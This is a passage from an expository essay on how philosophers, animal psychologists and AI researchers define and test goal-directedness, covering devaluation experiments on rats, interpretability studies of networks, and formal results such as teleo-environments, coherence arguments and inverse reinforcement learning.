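| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
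| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that wants the cheese should go right in the first and last cases and left in the other two. In the third case it should choose left *because* it will probably slide to the right. A mouse that had only learned to go right would not make this change.

To find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be on a particular square, the experimenter can then hand out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse wants only the cheese, its choice should stop depending on the ice, but if it wants to be on the right-hand square for its own sake, it should keep adapting to the ice. Unlike MEG, this experiment can distinguish a final goal from a step on the way to it.

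Kenton and colleagues contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it wouldn't grow if somebody widened the pipe. They argue that the measure of Orseau and colleagues, which depends only on what a system actually does, could wrongly classify this rock as an agent. A falling stone doesn't adapt either. If somebody stretches a net beneath it, the stone falls into the net instead of going round the edge to reach the ground, however often one repeats the trial.

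The ball in the bowl is less simple, because if somebody reshapes the bowl so that its lowest point is further left, the ball rolls further left, as if it had learned where the bottom was. But Kenton and colleagues also require a decision to stop responding to such changes when it no longer has any effect. If the ball is clamped in place before the bowl is reshaped, it still presses towards the new lowest point, although pressing achieves nothing, so its pressing is not a decision. A mouse, by contrast, has no reason to change its steps when they make no difference. A real mouse might change them anyway, but the proof that the method works excludes this by assuming that agents never switch between equally good choices for no reason.

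The test also helps with Scheffler's cat. Suppose mice stop using the hole and the cat has time to learn this. If it then waits somewhere else, its crouching depended on mice. If taking away the cream in the kitchen makes no difference, its crouching did not depend on cream, even though it would drink cream if offered some. These results are better evidence of the cat's goal than knowing what it would chase. But they come from many occasions, and the cat could have had an unusual reason for crouching on a particular afternoon.

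A thermostat, the standard example of negative feedback, does not qualify as an agent on its own. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The finished policy doesn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

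The definitions therefore classify some of the six test cases differently. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, Flint discusses the ball, and the other classifications follow from applying their definitions.

| System | Nagel | Flint | Kenton and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stone | No | At most weakly | No |
| Ball in a bowl | No | Weakly | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, together with the heated room | Only together with its designers |
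| Random walker | No | No | No |
| Mouse seeking cheese | Yes | Yes, together with the maze and cheese | Yes, if it can learn about the change |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Only if it can learn, or together with its programmers |

### What the experimenter has to choose

To use Flint's definition, an observer has to decide where the system ends, how to describe its configurations and which disturbances to try. The target set must also be small compared with the basin, which depends on how the observer counts configurations. The universe is moving towards disorder, but Flint points out that nearly all its possible configurations are disordered, so it is at best an extremely weak optimizing system. The observer also needs to set a time limit, because builders, trees and computers all eventually decay.

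Kenton and colleagues' method requires a list of variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter must be able to measure each variable, change how it depends on the others and let the system learn about the change. To guarantee a correct result, they also assume that agents always choose the best available policy. Another problem is that the method treats two agents that share a goal as one. In an example with a person and a robot that helps her, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

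The choice of variables can also change which goal the method finds. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint determines what kind of thermometer somebody builds, and this determines whether the readings are correct. If a modeller includes all three variables, the method labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If she leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision and the goal stays the same. If she leaves out only the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. The modellers could therefore disagree about the goal even if they all ran their experiments properly and got repeatable results.

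## Goals as states inside a system

A cat crouching at an empty mousehole makes no movement towards a mouse, so its behaviour gives an observer little evidence of its goal. Looking inside its brain might provide more. If a brain state represents a mouse and keeps the cat at the hole, then the cat is waiting for a mouse, whether or not one ever comes.

On this view, a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and causes its behaviour. This explains why a mouse keeps running if somebody removes the cheese without its noticing, since the removal doesn't change the state of its brain. It also excludes the falling stone and the ball in the bowl, because neither contains anything that represents where it ends up.

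*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* puts the idea in computational terms. Roughly, an agent is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense if one can divide its workings into a goal and a process that pursues it. Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, one program may get through a maze by searching the possible routes, and another by following good rules of thumb.

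### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

The philosopher John Searle (1992) thought that people who attribute goals to anything that behaves suitably are confusing different kinds of statement. "I am thirsty" reports a state the speaker really has, with *original* or intrinsic intentionality. "My lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn is in some ways like a thirsty person, which is *as-if* intentionality. A French sentence about thirst is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived* from theirs. Searle warned that without these distinctions everything would have a mind, and even water running downhill would count as trying to reach the bottom by finding the easiest route.

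Dennett (1987) replied that nobody has original intentionality in this sense, including people. He imagined a drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. If the owner moves it to Panama, a local coin of the same size puts it into the same state. Whether the machine is recognising Panamanian coins or mistaking them for quarters depends on what people use it for, not on anything inside it. Dennett thought human brains differ only in that natural selection designed them. He also imagined someone who wants to survive in hibernation for centuries and builds a robot to protect her. The robot has to find energy and make its own plans, but its goals derive from hers. If human goals derive from natural selection in a similar way, being derived doesn't make a goal any less real.

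This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine can't have goals because somebody designed it. It doesn't answer Searle's main point, which is that a person feels thirst and a lawn doesn't. But Searle tied original intentionality to consciousness, and there is no agreed way to detect consciousness even in a mouse, so his distinction is of little use for a formal definition.

### Representations, thermostats and a very large table

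Jerry Fodor (1975) argued for inner representations without appealing to consciousness. To choose what to do, an agent has to compare actions it has not taken and results that have not happened. These don't exist yet and can't affect the choice, so something that already exists inside the agent must represent them.

Dennett replied with an example he had heard from a chess program's designer, who said that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, but nothing in the rival program's code stated such an aim. Fodor (1987) accepted that a system can follow a rule that is not written down inside it, but insisted that the program does contain representations of the board and of the moves it is considering. The example therefore shows that some goals people attribute are only tendencies. It does not show whether a system could choose between outcomes without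 representing them.

A thermostat seems to meet Fodor's demand in a small way. In a simple model, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the boiler, so a state inside the thermostat both indicates the temperature and controls the boiler. Fred Dretske (1988) still denied that the thermostat acts for reasons of its own. The strip controls the boiler because an engineer knew what its bending indicates and connected it. What the strip indicates therefore explains what the engineer did, but not what the thermostat does. A mouse that has learned a maze, by contrast, has a brain state that indicates cheese on the right. That state came to control the mouse's running because running right had brought it cheese, so what the state indicates helps explain why it makes the mouse run.

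Dennett saw no reason why learning should matter so much more than natural selection or engineering. If engineers made a perfect copy of the trained mouse, the copy would run to the cheese and go round a brick. But it would have learned nothing, so on Dretske's view it would not yet be running for a reason of its own. This is awkward for anyone who thinks goals are inside a system, because the mouse and its copy are the same inside.

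Ned Block (1981) devised the best-known argument that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as the programmers could, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. A mechanical mouse could work the same way, using a table that lists a movement for every possible sequence of sights and smells. It would go round bricks, avoid cats and follow the cheese wherever someone moved it, but it would contain only the table.

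Dennett answered that nobody could build such a machine. If the mechanical mouse can distinguish only ten scenes and makes a hundred moves, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of scenes, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that behaves so flexibly must work out its movements from something much smaller than such a table, so behaviour is good *evidence* of how a system is organised inside. But Block was arguing about what intelligence is, and a machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition.

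Dennett had already left some room for inner states in 1981, when he wrote that if the intentional stance works for some object, people try to interpret some of its inner states as representations, and that only their role in regulating behaviour could make them representations. Believing in such states does not require believing in a non-physical cause. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that attributing thoughts to animals is justified only if it explains their behaviour, but that the explanation need not supply causes for events that have no physical causes.

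### Testing whether a rat wants the food

The philosopher Colin Allen (1995) proposed using philosophical theories of this kind as starting points for experiments, rather than arguing in advance about which things could have such states. Animal psychologists already had a suitable experiment. A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food and have learned that pressing produces it. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it. In that case the rat has a *habit*, and nothing that causes the pressing represents food.

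Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated these possibilities by *outcome devaluation*, which means making the food less attractive without letting the rat find out what pressing now brings. The experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that did not depend on pressing.
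2. The experimenters gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned. The other half, the control group, acquired an aversion to the second food.
3. All the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced any food.

The rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the control group. Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general effect of the treatment cannot explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once giving the two foods on separate days and once alternating them within each session, and got the same result. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

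A simple model shows why the final test has to take place without food. Suppose that a habit consists of a single number, the strength of the tendency to press, which starts at 0. Each rewarded press moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, and each unrewarded press moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. After 20 rewarded presses, its strength is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A rat with a goal needs two numbers, the chance that pressing brings food and the value of the food:

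value of pressing = P(food | press) × V(food).

If pressing brings food nine times in ten and the food is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.9. When illness lowers the value of the food to 0.1, the value of pressing falls at once to 0.09. The habit stays at 0.88 because nothing has happened at the lever to change it. If the lever kept delivering the unpleasant food, a rat with only a habit would also learn to stop, and the experimenters could not tell habit from goal-directed pressing. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* describes a test in which pressing brings no food for five minutes, then brings food for 25 minutes.

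Later experiments showed that a rat may need to taste the food again before its aversion affects what it does. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get a drink. In one session the drink was sugar solution. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, immediately after that session. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

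During the sugar session, the two groups had behaved almost identically, performing the first action 5.8 and 5.5 times a minute and the second 6.9 and 6.5 times. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the groups did not differ in how often they performed the first. In another experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar. Those that then tasted it again performed the first action less often than those that had tasted only water.

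Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. They think the second action, which comes just before the reward, responds directly to cues the rat associates with the reward. The first depends on what the rat has learned about the reward's value by consuming it. Slowing down near the food tray is therefore weaker evidence that a rat was acting for the sake of the food than giving up an earlier step would be.

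### When a goal becomes a habit

Practice can remove the effect of devaluation. In experiments by Adams (1982), rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after acquiring an aversion to the food, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats without the aversion. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports a related result for food that became less valuable because the rats were less hungry. Rats that had eaten the pellets in this state pressed less, but the size of the effect depended on how much training they had had.

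*Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* describes mice that pressed a lever out of habit. After lithium chloride devalued the food pellets, the mice ate significantly fewer of them, but later pressed the lever as often as mice that still liked the food. Goal-directed behavior does not always come before habit, however. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes a form of learning in which rats are insensitive to devaluation from the start.

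Two rats can therefore press the same lever for the same food at the same rate, one because it wants the food and the other out of habit. A record of their training would not show the difference, so any measure based only on that record would treat them alike. This is the best experimental support for the view that goals depend on what is inside a system.

Dennett could accept all of this. Experimenters find the difference by watching what the rats do in new circumstances, and the assumption that a rat wants food predicts one rat's behaviour better than the other's. Block's mechanical mouse could also pass the test if its table had suitable entries, but real rats have no such table. A rat that stops pressing has learned in one situation that the lever brings pellets and in another that the pellets are unpleasant, so it must have stored enough about the pellets to connect the two lessons.

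Devaluation tests only for the desire. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) therefore restate, in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, two requirements they proposed in 1990. To justify explaining an action by beliefs and desires, experimenters have to show that it depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action produces it. They can test for the belief by changing what the action does.

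One way is to withhold food whenever the animal performs the action. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food, and pecked at the light. The experimenters then cancelled the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so the light once again came before food, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but instead it brought the pecking back.

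Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected to this kind of argument. Chicks in another experiment kept approaching a food bowl although this usually failed, but they got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might have been enough for them to keep believing that it worked. The pigeon's cycles are hard to explain in that way. Heyes and Dickinson concede that an animal can fail their tests for other reasons. For example, rats trained to get sugar solution when hungry adjust their behaviour when they become thirsty only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this could wrongly conclude that the rats were not acting to get the sugar.

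Even so, these criteria exclude some things, as Heyes and Dickinson intended. They note that people are tempted to use beliefs and desires to explain even why a sunflower turns towards the light, and they argue that nobody should believe in such states until scientists can say when the explanation would be wrong.

### Cells that track progress

Devaluation experiments show that a rat has stored something about the food, but they don't show how it is stored. To investigate this, El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) studied the frontal cortex of mice. The mice learned to visit four places in a repeating order, with a reward at each, and then had to learn new sets of places. Many cells fired at a particular stage of the trip to the next reward, such as halfway, regardless of where the reward was or how long the trip took.

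Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this study that mice can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, and that they instead represent their progress through a task. The cells are evidence against the simple idea that the brain holds an image of the cheese and compares it with the scene. But a mouse can't be halfway to a reward unless something determines which reward it is heading for. El-Gaby and colleagues also found cells whose firing depended on how far the mouse had moved through the sequence since visiting a particular place. The brain may spread information about a goal over many cells rather than keep it in one spot.

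### Reading goals from artificial networks

Researchers can record and alter every part of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a mouse. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to recognise goal-directedness with a *classifier*, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. They began with small decision problems of ten situations and four actions. For half of these problems they computed a policy that was optimal for some reward, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. The classifier estimated the probability *p* that a given policy came from the first half, and they defined its goal-directedness as

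G = p / (1 − p).

For example, if *p* is 0.8, G is 4. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in any one situation forever, which optimal policies tended not to do.

They then applied a looser version to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on mathematics problems by correcting one randomly chosen token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others by correcting every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity learned to tell the two kinds apart. It also worked on models trained on a different set of problems, with over 70 per cent accuracy in some tests, and it placed models corrected on ten tokens between the other two kinds.

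Xu and Rivera call this evidence preliminary. They liken infrequent correction to a reward that comes only at the end of a long task, which an agent would have to plan for. But a model may have a goal or lack one regardless of how often it is corrected. The classifier detected how the models were trained and could not have identified their goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify the goal itself from a network's raw weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of points. They then used another classifier to identify which task each network had learned from its weights. Neither a linear nor a non-linear classifier did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals cannot be distinguished by examining a network's internals.

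The experiment is much too small to support this. A network's weights determine its answer to every point, so if two tasks require different answers, the weights must contain information that distinguishes the tasks. Anyone could recover that information by running the network on points from both tasks. If one network solves both, there is no difference to find. Raw weights are also a poor place to look, because one can reorder ten units in a hidden layer in 3,628,800 ways without changing what the network does. Sorting points into two groups is also hardly pursuing a goal, since the network's answers don't affect what happens next.

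Other researchers have had more success by observing and changing a network's activity while it acts. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to steer a simulated mouse to cheese in mazes. They identified 11 channels, or groups of units, that track where the cheese is, and could partly control where the mouse went by altering those channels.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides stronger evidence for inner plans. The researchers studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They found activity that represents where the player will go and how it will push each box, and altered it to make the network follow a different plan. For the player's route, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which of the three layers they altered, compared with 28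 to 34 per cent when they made the same kind of change using directions from an untrained classifier. For the boxes' routes, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent. These states therefore help cause the network's behaviour. But they are plans for reaching a goal, and changing a plan does not show where the network represents the goal, or whether it represents it separately at all.

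Language models are harder to interpret. In their grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues recovered the layout of the grid and several of the model's planned moves from its activity. The activity contained more information about the layout and later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. A model can contain such information without using it, so this is weaker evidence of inner plans than the Sokoban experiments, which changed what the network did.

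### Interpreting inner states consistently

A state that changes with the position of the cheese doesn't necessarily represent the cheese. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when we can treat a system's states as beliefs. It uses an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each inner state a set of probabilities about some hidden part of the world. The map must be consistent, meaning that when an input moves the system to a new state, the probabilities assigned to that state are those Bayes' rule gives by updating the old ones on that input.

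One of their examples is a machine that sees a series of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose there are two possible coins, equally likely at the start. Coin A lands heads 80 per cent of the time and coin B 20 per cent. Each head then multiplies the odds on coin A by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so when the stored number is *d*,

odds on coin A = 4ᵈ.

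The map assigns state 1 a belief of 0.80 that the coin is A. If the next toss is another head, the machine moves to state 2, to which the map assigns a belief of 0.94, as Bayes' rule requires. But the same machine also fits an interpretation in which one coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent.

| Heads minus tails | Belief in coin A, if the coins land heads 80% and 20% of the time | Belief in coin A, if they land heads 60% and 40% of the time |
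| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Both columns give consistent interpretations of the machine, and so would many others. The machine's workings don't favour any one interpretation, or even require it to be about coins. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a designer's intention or natural selection might decide between interpretations.

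Consistency rules out some interpretations of a system. If the same input can take a system from one state to either of two others, those two states must stand for the same belief, because Bayes' rule gives only one updated belief. So if any input could take a system from any state to any other, all its states would have to stand for the same belief, and it could not be learning anything. But every system has a trivial interpretation in which there is nothing to learn.

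Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent cannot see the state of the world directly and has to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. An observer may interpret a system as solving such a problem if the system's states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs and it always takes the best action given those beliefs. In their example, the system's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that the world is in the first of two conditions. The system takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise.

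The beliefs need only be consistent, not true, so this definition also covers a mouse that runs towards cheese that is no longer there. But the rewards exist only in the interpretation. The system never receives them, and nothing inside it has to represent them. Biehl and Virgo start from inner states, but unlike Fodor, they don't require something inside the system to represent the goal.

The goal attributed to a system also changes with the beliefs attributed to it. Suppose the coin machine has one chance to bet on coin A, and that it bets in state 2 but not in state 1. If the coins land heads 80 and 20 per cent of the time, this is rational when a wrong bet costs between 4 and 16 times as much as a right bet wins. If they land heads 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the cost must be between 1.5 and 2.25 times the winnings. The same machine would count as very cautious in the first case and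 only slightly cautious in the second. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) continues this line of research by interpreting only a system's outward behaviour.

### Different insides and different surroundings

A mouse and a robot may both pursue cheese although their insides have little in common. Rajcic and Søgaard consider this a serious problem for anyone who looks for goals in inner states. It is a problem for a classifier that learns from one system and has to recognise goals in another, but much less of a problem for a definition. Clocks can contain springs, pendulums or quartz crystals, but each has some part that keeps the time. Similarly, a definition can require a state that represents the outcome, such that altering the state redirects the behaviour, whatever the state is made of.

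This view is close to Dennett's because it defines the state by its effect on behaviour, but the two differ over Block's table. Each entry in the table stores one movement for one history, so changing an entry changes only one reaction and can't send the mechanical mouse after bread instead of cheese. In the maze-solving network, researchers could redirect the mouse by changing a few channels. Similarly, a single change in how much a rat with a goal values the food changes how often it presses the lever. On this definition, the network and the rat have goals and the table doesn't, even if all three behave alike until someone intervenes.

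What a goal is about may depend on things outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Like the drinks machine in Panama, it would be in the same inner state in front of some other yellow thing. An experimenter could put yellow soap in the maze and watch what the mouse does when it finds it. If the mouse sniffs the soap and keeps searching, yellow was only a sign of what it wanted. If it stops searching and tries to eat the soap, nothing inside it distinguishes cheese from other yellow things, and anyone who still says its goal is cheese is relying on where it learned to search.

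## Whether every system has a goal, and whether behaviour settles which

The mouse that mistakes yellow soap for cheese clearly wants something, even if observers disagree about what. Light doesn't seem to want anything, yet physicists can work out its path as if it were trying to arrive as soon as possible. Light travelling from a lamp to a coin at the bottom of a pond bends at the surface, because it moves more slowly in water than in air. The bent path takes less time than any other route to the coin. A lifeguard can also save time by running some way along the beach before diving in, because she runs faster than she swims.

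Under some definitions, a thing has a goal if its behaviour is the best way of achieving some result. Light and nearly everything else may meet that condition.

### Laws of physics that resemble purposes

Thrown balls allow a similar description. Physicists take the ball's energy of motion at each moment, subtract the energy it has because of its height, and add up the differences over the whole flight. The total is the *action*:

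S = ∫ (½*mv*² − *mgh*) d*t*,

where *m* is the ball's mass, *v* its speed, *h* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it two seconds later, and let *g* be 10 m/s² for simplicity. The table gives the action for some imaginary flights that also last two seconds. In each one the ball slows down and speeds up at a steady rate, but it reaches a different height.

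| Greatest height | Action (joule-seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 m | 0 |
| 4 m | −32.0 |
| 5 m | −33.3 |
| 6 m | −32.0 |
| 10 m | 0 |

A real ball rises 5 m, so it follows the path with the least action, as if it were economising.

The laws require the total time or action to be *stationary*, rather than the least possible, which means that tiny changes to the path make practically no difference to it. The lowest total is stationary, but the highest can also be. Imagine a circular mirror facing inwards, with a radius of 1 m, a lamp half a metre to the left of its centre and an eye half a metre to the right. Light that reflects from the top of the mirror travels 2.24 m to the eye. If it reflected from a point 30 degrees further round, it would travel only 2.19 m, but it doesn't take that route. Anyone who thinks that light tries to save time would have to say that it makes a mistake here, although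 it obeys the same law as in the pond.

Physicists also choose the destination. A lamp shines in every direction, and most of its light never reaches the coin. The rule about time applies only to the light that does, so the rest doesn't break it. Similarly, the calculation for the ball assumes that it comes back after two seconds. On the Moon, a ball thrown at the same speed stays up for about twelve seconds. It doesn't adjust its speed to return in two, so the thrower would have to throw it more gently.

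Several of the accounts above can therefore explain why few people think that light or balls have goals. A card between the lamp and the coin stops the light, just as it stops James's iron filings, so light fails the test of persistence. For Dennett, a goal would add nothing, because the ordinary laws of motion predict the same path about as briefly, one moment at a time, without mentioning where it ends. Anyone who thinks a goal requires an inner representation can point out that a ball contains none. A definition that requires only that behaviour be optimal for something can't exclude light or balls on any of these grounds.

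### An environment that stands for belief and goal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) investigated how much such a definition would exclude. They revised the paper in 2025 and published the proofs in a companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

A theorist might study a robot that somebody else designed. She knows its policy, meaning how it would respond to any series of inputs, but nothing about its insides. To treat it as an agent, she attributes to it an imaginary environment that receives its actions and sends back sensor signals. At each step, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the robot can't see. On this interpretation, the robot's goal is to make it as likely as possible that success occurs at least once. The theorist may attribute that environment to the robot if no other policy would do better in it.

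McGregor and colleagues call this a *teleo-environment*. It represents the robot's beliefs by specifying how actions lead to signals, and its goal by specifying what counts as success. It need not resemble the robot's real surroundings, so this approach also covers the mouse running towards cheese that is no longer there.

An example in the paper shows why she might be unable to separate the belief from the goal. At the first step, an agent succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which of these happened. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first one. If the agent wants to succeed at least once, its chances are

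0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 if it takes A, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 if it takes B.

It should therefore take B and ignore environment X, even though it is probably in X, because in X it has already succeeded and nothing it does now matters. An agent that wanted as many successes as possible would take A, which would give it 1.8 successes on average instead of 1.

An observer who sees the agent take B can explain the choice in at least two ways. The agent may know that it is probably in X but have an unusual goal that requires only one success. Or it may have the ordinary goal of succeeding now but be wrongly convinced that it is in Y.

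McGregor and colleagues prove that the theorist can always describe an optimal agent's beliefs as changing by *value-laden filtering*. This means that she updates them by Bayes' rule on both the signals the agent receives and the assumption that it has not yet succeeded. If she prefers ordinary Bayesian updating, she can instead attribute to the agent an environment in which success never occurs more than once. She can't determine which description to use from the agent's behaviour.

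### A theorem about optimal behaviour

Every policy is optimal for some environment, because if success is impossible, no policy is better than any other. To get a more informative result, McGregor and colleagues ask when a policy is *uniquely* optimal, so that someone who knew the environment could work out exactly what the system would do. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never leaves anything to chance.

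A random policy can't be uniquely optimal because it is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. Suppose a mouse tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right. If going right succeeds with probability 0.7 and going left with probability 0.3, tossing the coin succeeds with probability 0.5, so the mouse would do better to go right. If both directions succeed equally often, tossing the coin is only as good as going right.

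The proof that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for something uses an environment that tests for that policy. In the environment attributed to a mouse that always steps right, each step brings success with probability ¾ as long as the mouse has never stepped left. After one step left, success is impossible forever.

A mouse that always steps right is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (¼)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. A mouse that steps left at its first move has only a ¾ chance of succeeding, since the first success signal comes at the same time as the move. If it first steps left at its third move, the chance is 1 − (¼)³, or 63/64. Any departure from the policy of always stepping right therefore reduces its chance of success. The same construction works for any deterministic policy, however complicated, because the environment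 can be designed so that success requires whatever the system would have done anyway. The environment's random signals test the system in every situation that could arise.

If having a goal meant being uniquely optimal for something, we would have to classify the six test cases strangely. The stone always falls, so it would have a goal. So would the ball in the bowl, the thermostat, and a chess program that never chooses at random. The random walker would not, which is right, but neither would the mouse that steps towards the cheese nine times in ten.

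McGregor and colleagues describe their result as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It counts against trying to identify agents by checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some task. They say the agents-and-devices test of Orseau and colleagues has to overcome this difficulty. But that test also includes the prior plausibility of each goal, so an observer can discount a goal like "never step left". The theorem therefore doesn't show that the test is useless.

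The authors also accept that their framework cannot rank the environments that fit a system. They doubt that it is often useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does. Dennett thought the intentional stance much more productive for some systems than for others, and they say their work leaves out this part of his view.

### Any behaviour maximises something

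Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler construction. It responds to some people's argument that a very intelligent AI system would pursue goals. Mathematicians have shown that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Anyone whose choices break the conditions is following a strategy that another strategy beats. A very intelligent system would presumably notice and avoid such strategies, so it should look like a maximiser of expected utility. These people inferred from this that it would pursue goals.

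Shah objects to this last step. Take any policy at all, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action. Then define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Over 20 steps, the system scores 20, the highest possible total, and a system that departs from the policy once scores 19. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues against Shah's conclusion but illustrates his construction with a creature that only twitches. The creature maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

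This seems to make the mathematical conditions empty. Shah replies that most of them concern choices between gambles. Where chance plays no part, they require only that preferences not be circular. Suppose a woman pays a penny to swap her apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for her original apple. If she cares only about fruit and money, she has wasted three pence. But if her utility can depend on the whole history, she may prefer a history in which she makes three swaps. An observer who allows such preferences can never find a contradiction in her choices.

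Both constructions have the same weakness as Dennett's story about the lectern, because nobody can write them down without already knowing what the system will do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between consistent choice and pursuing a goal. Shah refutes the definition of a goal as whatever utility function a system maximises, but a definition that limits which utility functions count can still succeed.

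### One choice, many rewards

Even if everyone agreed that a mouse has a goal, its behaviour might not reveal which one. Computer scientists use the term *inverse reinforcement learning* for working out from an agent's behaviour what reward it is trying to obtain. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of driving. Listing everything a good driver cares about would be exhausting, so one might try to infer the list from how people drive.

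Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started by describing all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. There are always many. Suppose a mouse in a corridor has cheese five squares to its right and bread two squares to its left, and can have only one of them. As in the earlier corridor, each step of delay after the first reduces the value of food by a fifth. If the cheese is worth *c* and the bread *b*, going right is optimal whenever

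0.8⁴*c* ≥ 0.8*b*, which is the same as *c* ≥ 1.95*b* (approximately).

A mouse that goes right might therefore like cheese twice as much as bread or a thousand times as much, or it might dislike bread. It might also care about neither, since the condition holds when both are worth 0. As Martin points out in a university lecture, a reward that is the same everywhere explains any policy.

This calculation assumes that the mouse makes the best choice. Without that assumption, many more explanations fit.

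### Three explanations of one mouse

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the policy that the two produce together, and has to infer both from it.

Suppose a mouse at a junction can go left or right. Let *R* be a reward function that gives 1 for cheese and −10 for meeting a cat, and let −*R* be the same function with the signs reversed.

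| What is at the junction | What the mouse does | *R* for left and right | −*R* for left and right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese on the left | Goes left | 1 and 0 | −1 and 0 |
| Cheese on the right | Goes right | 0 and 1 | 0 and −1 |
| Cheese and a cat on the right | Goes left | 0 and −9 | 0 and 9 |

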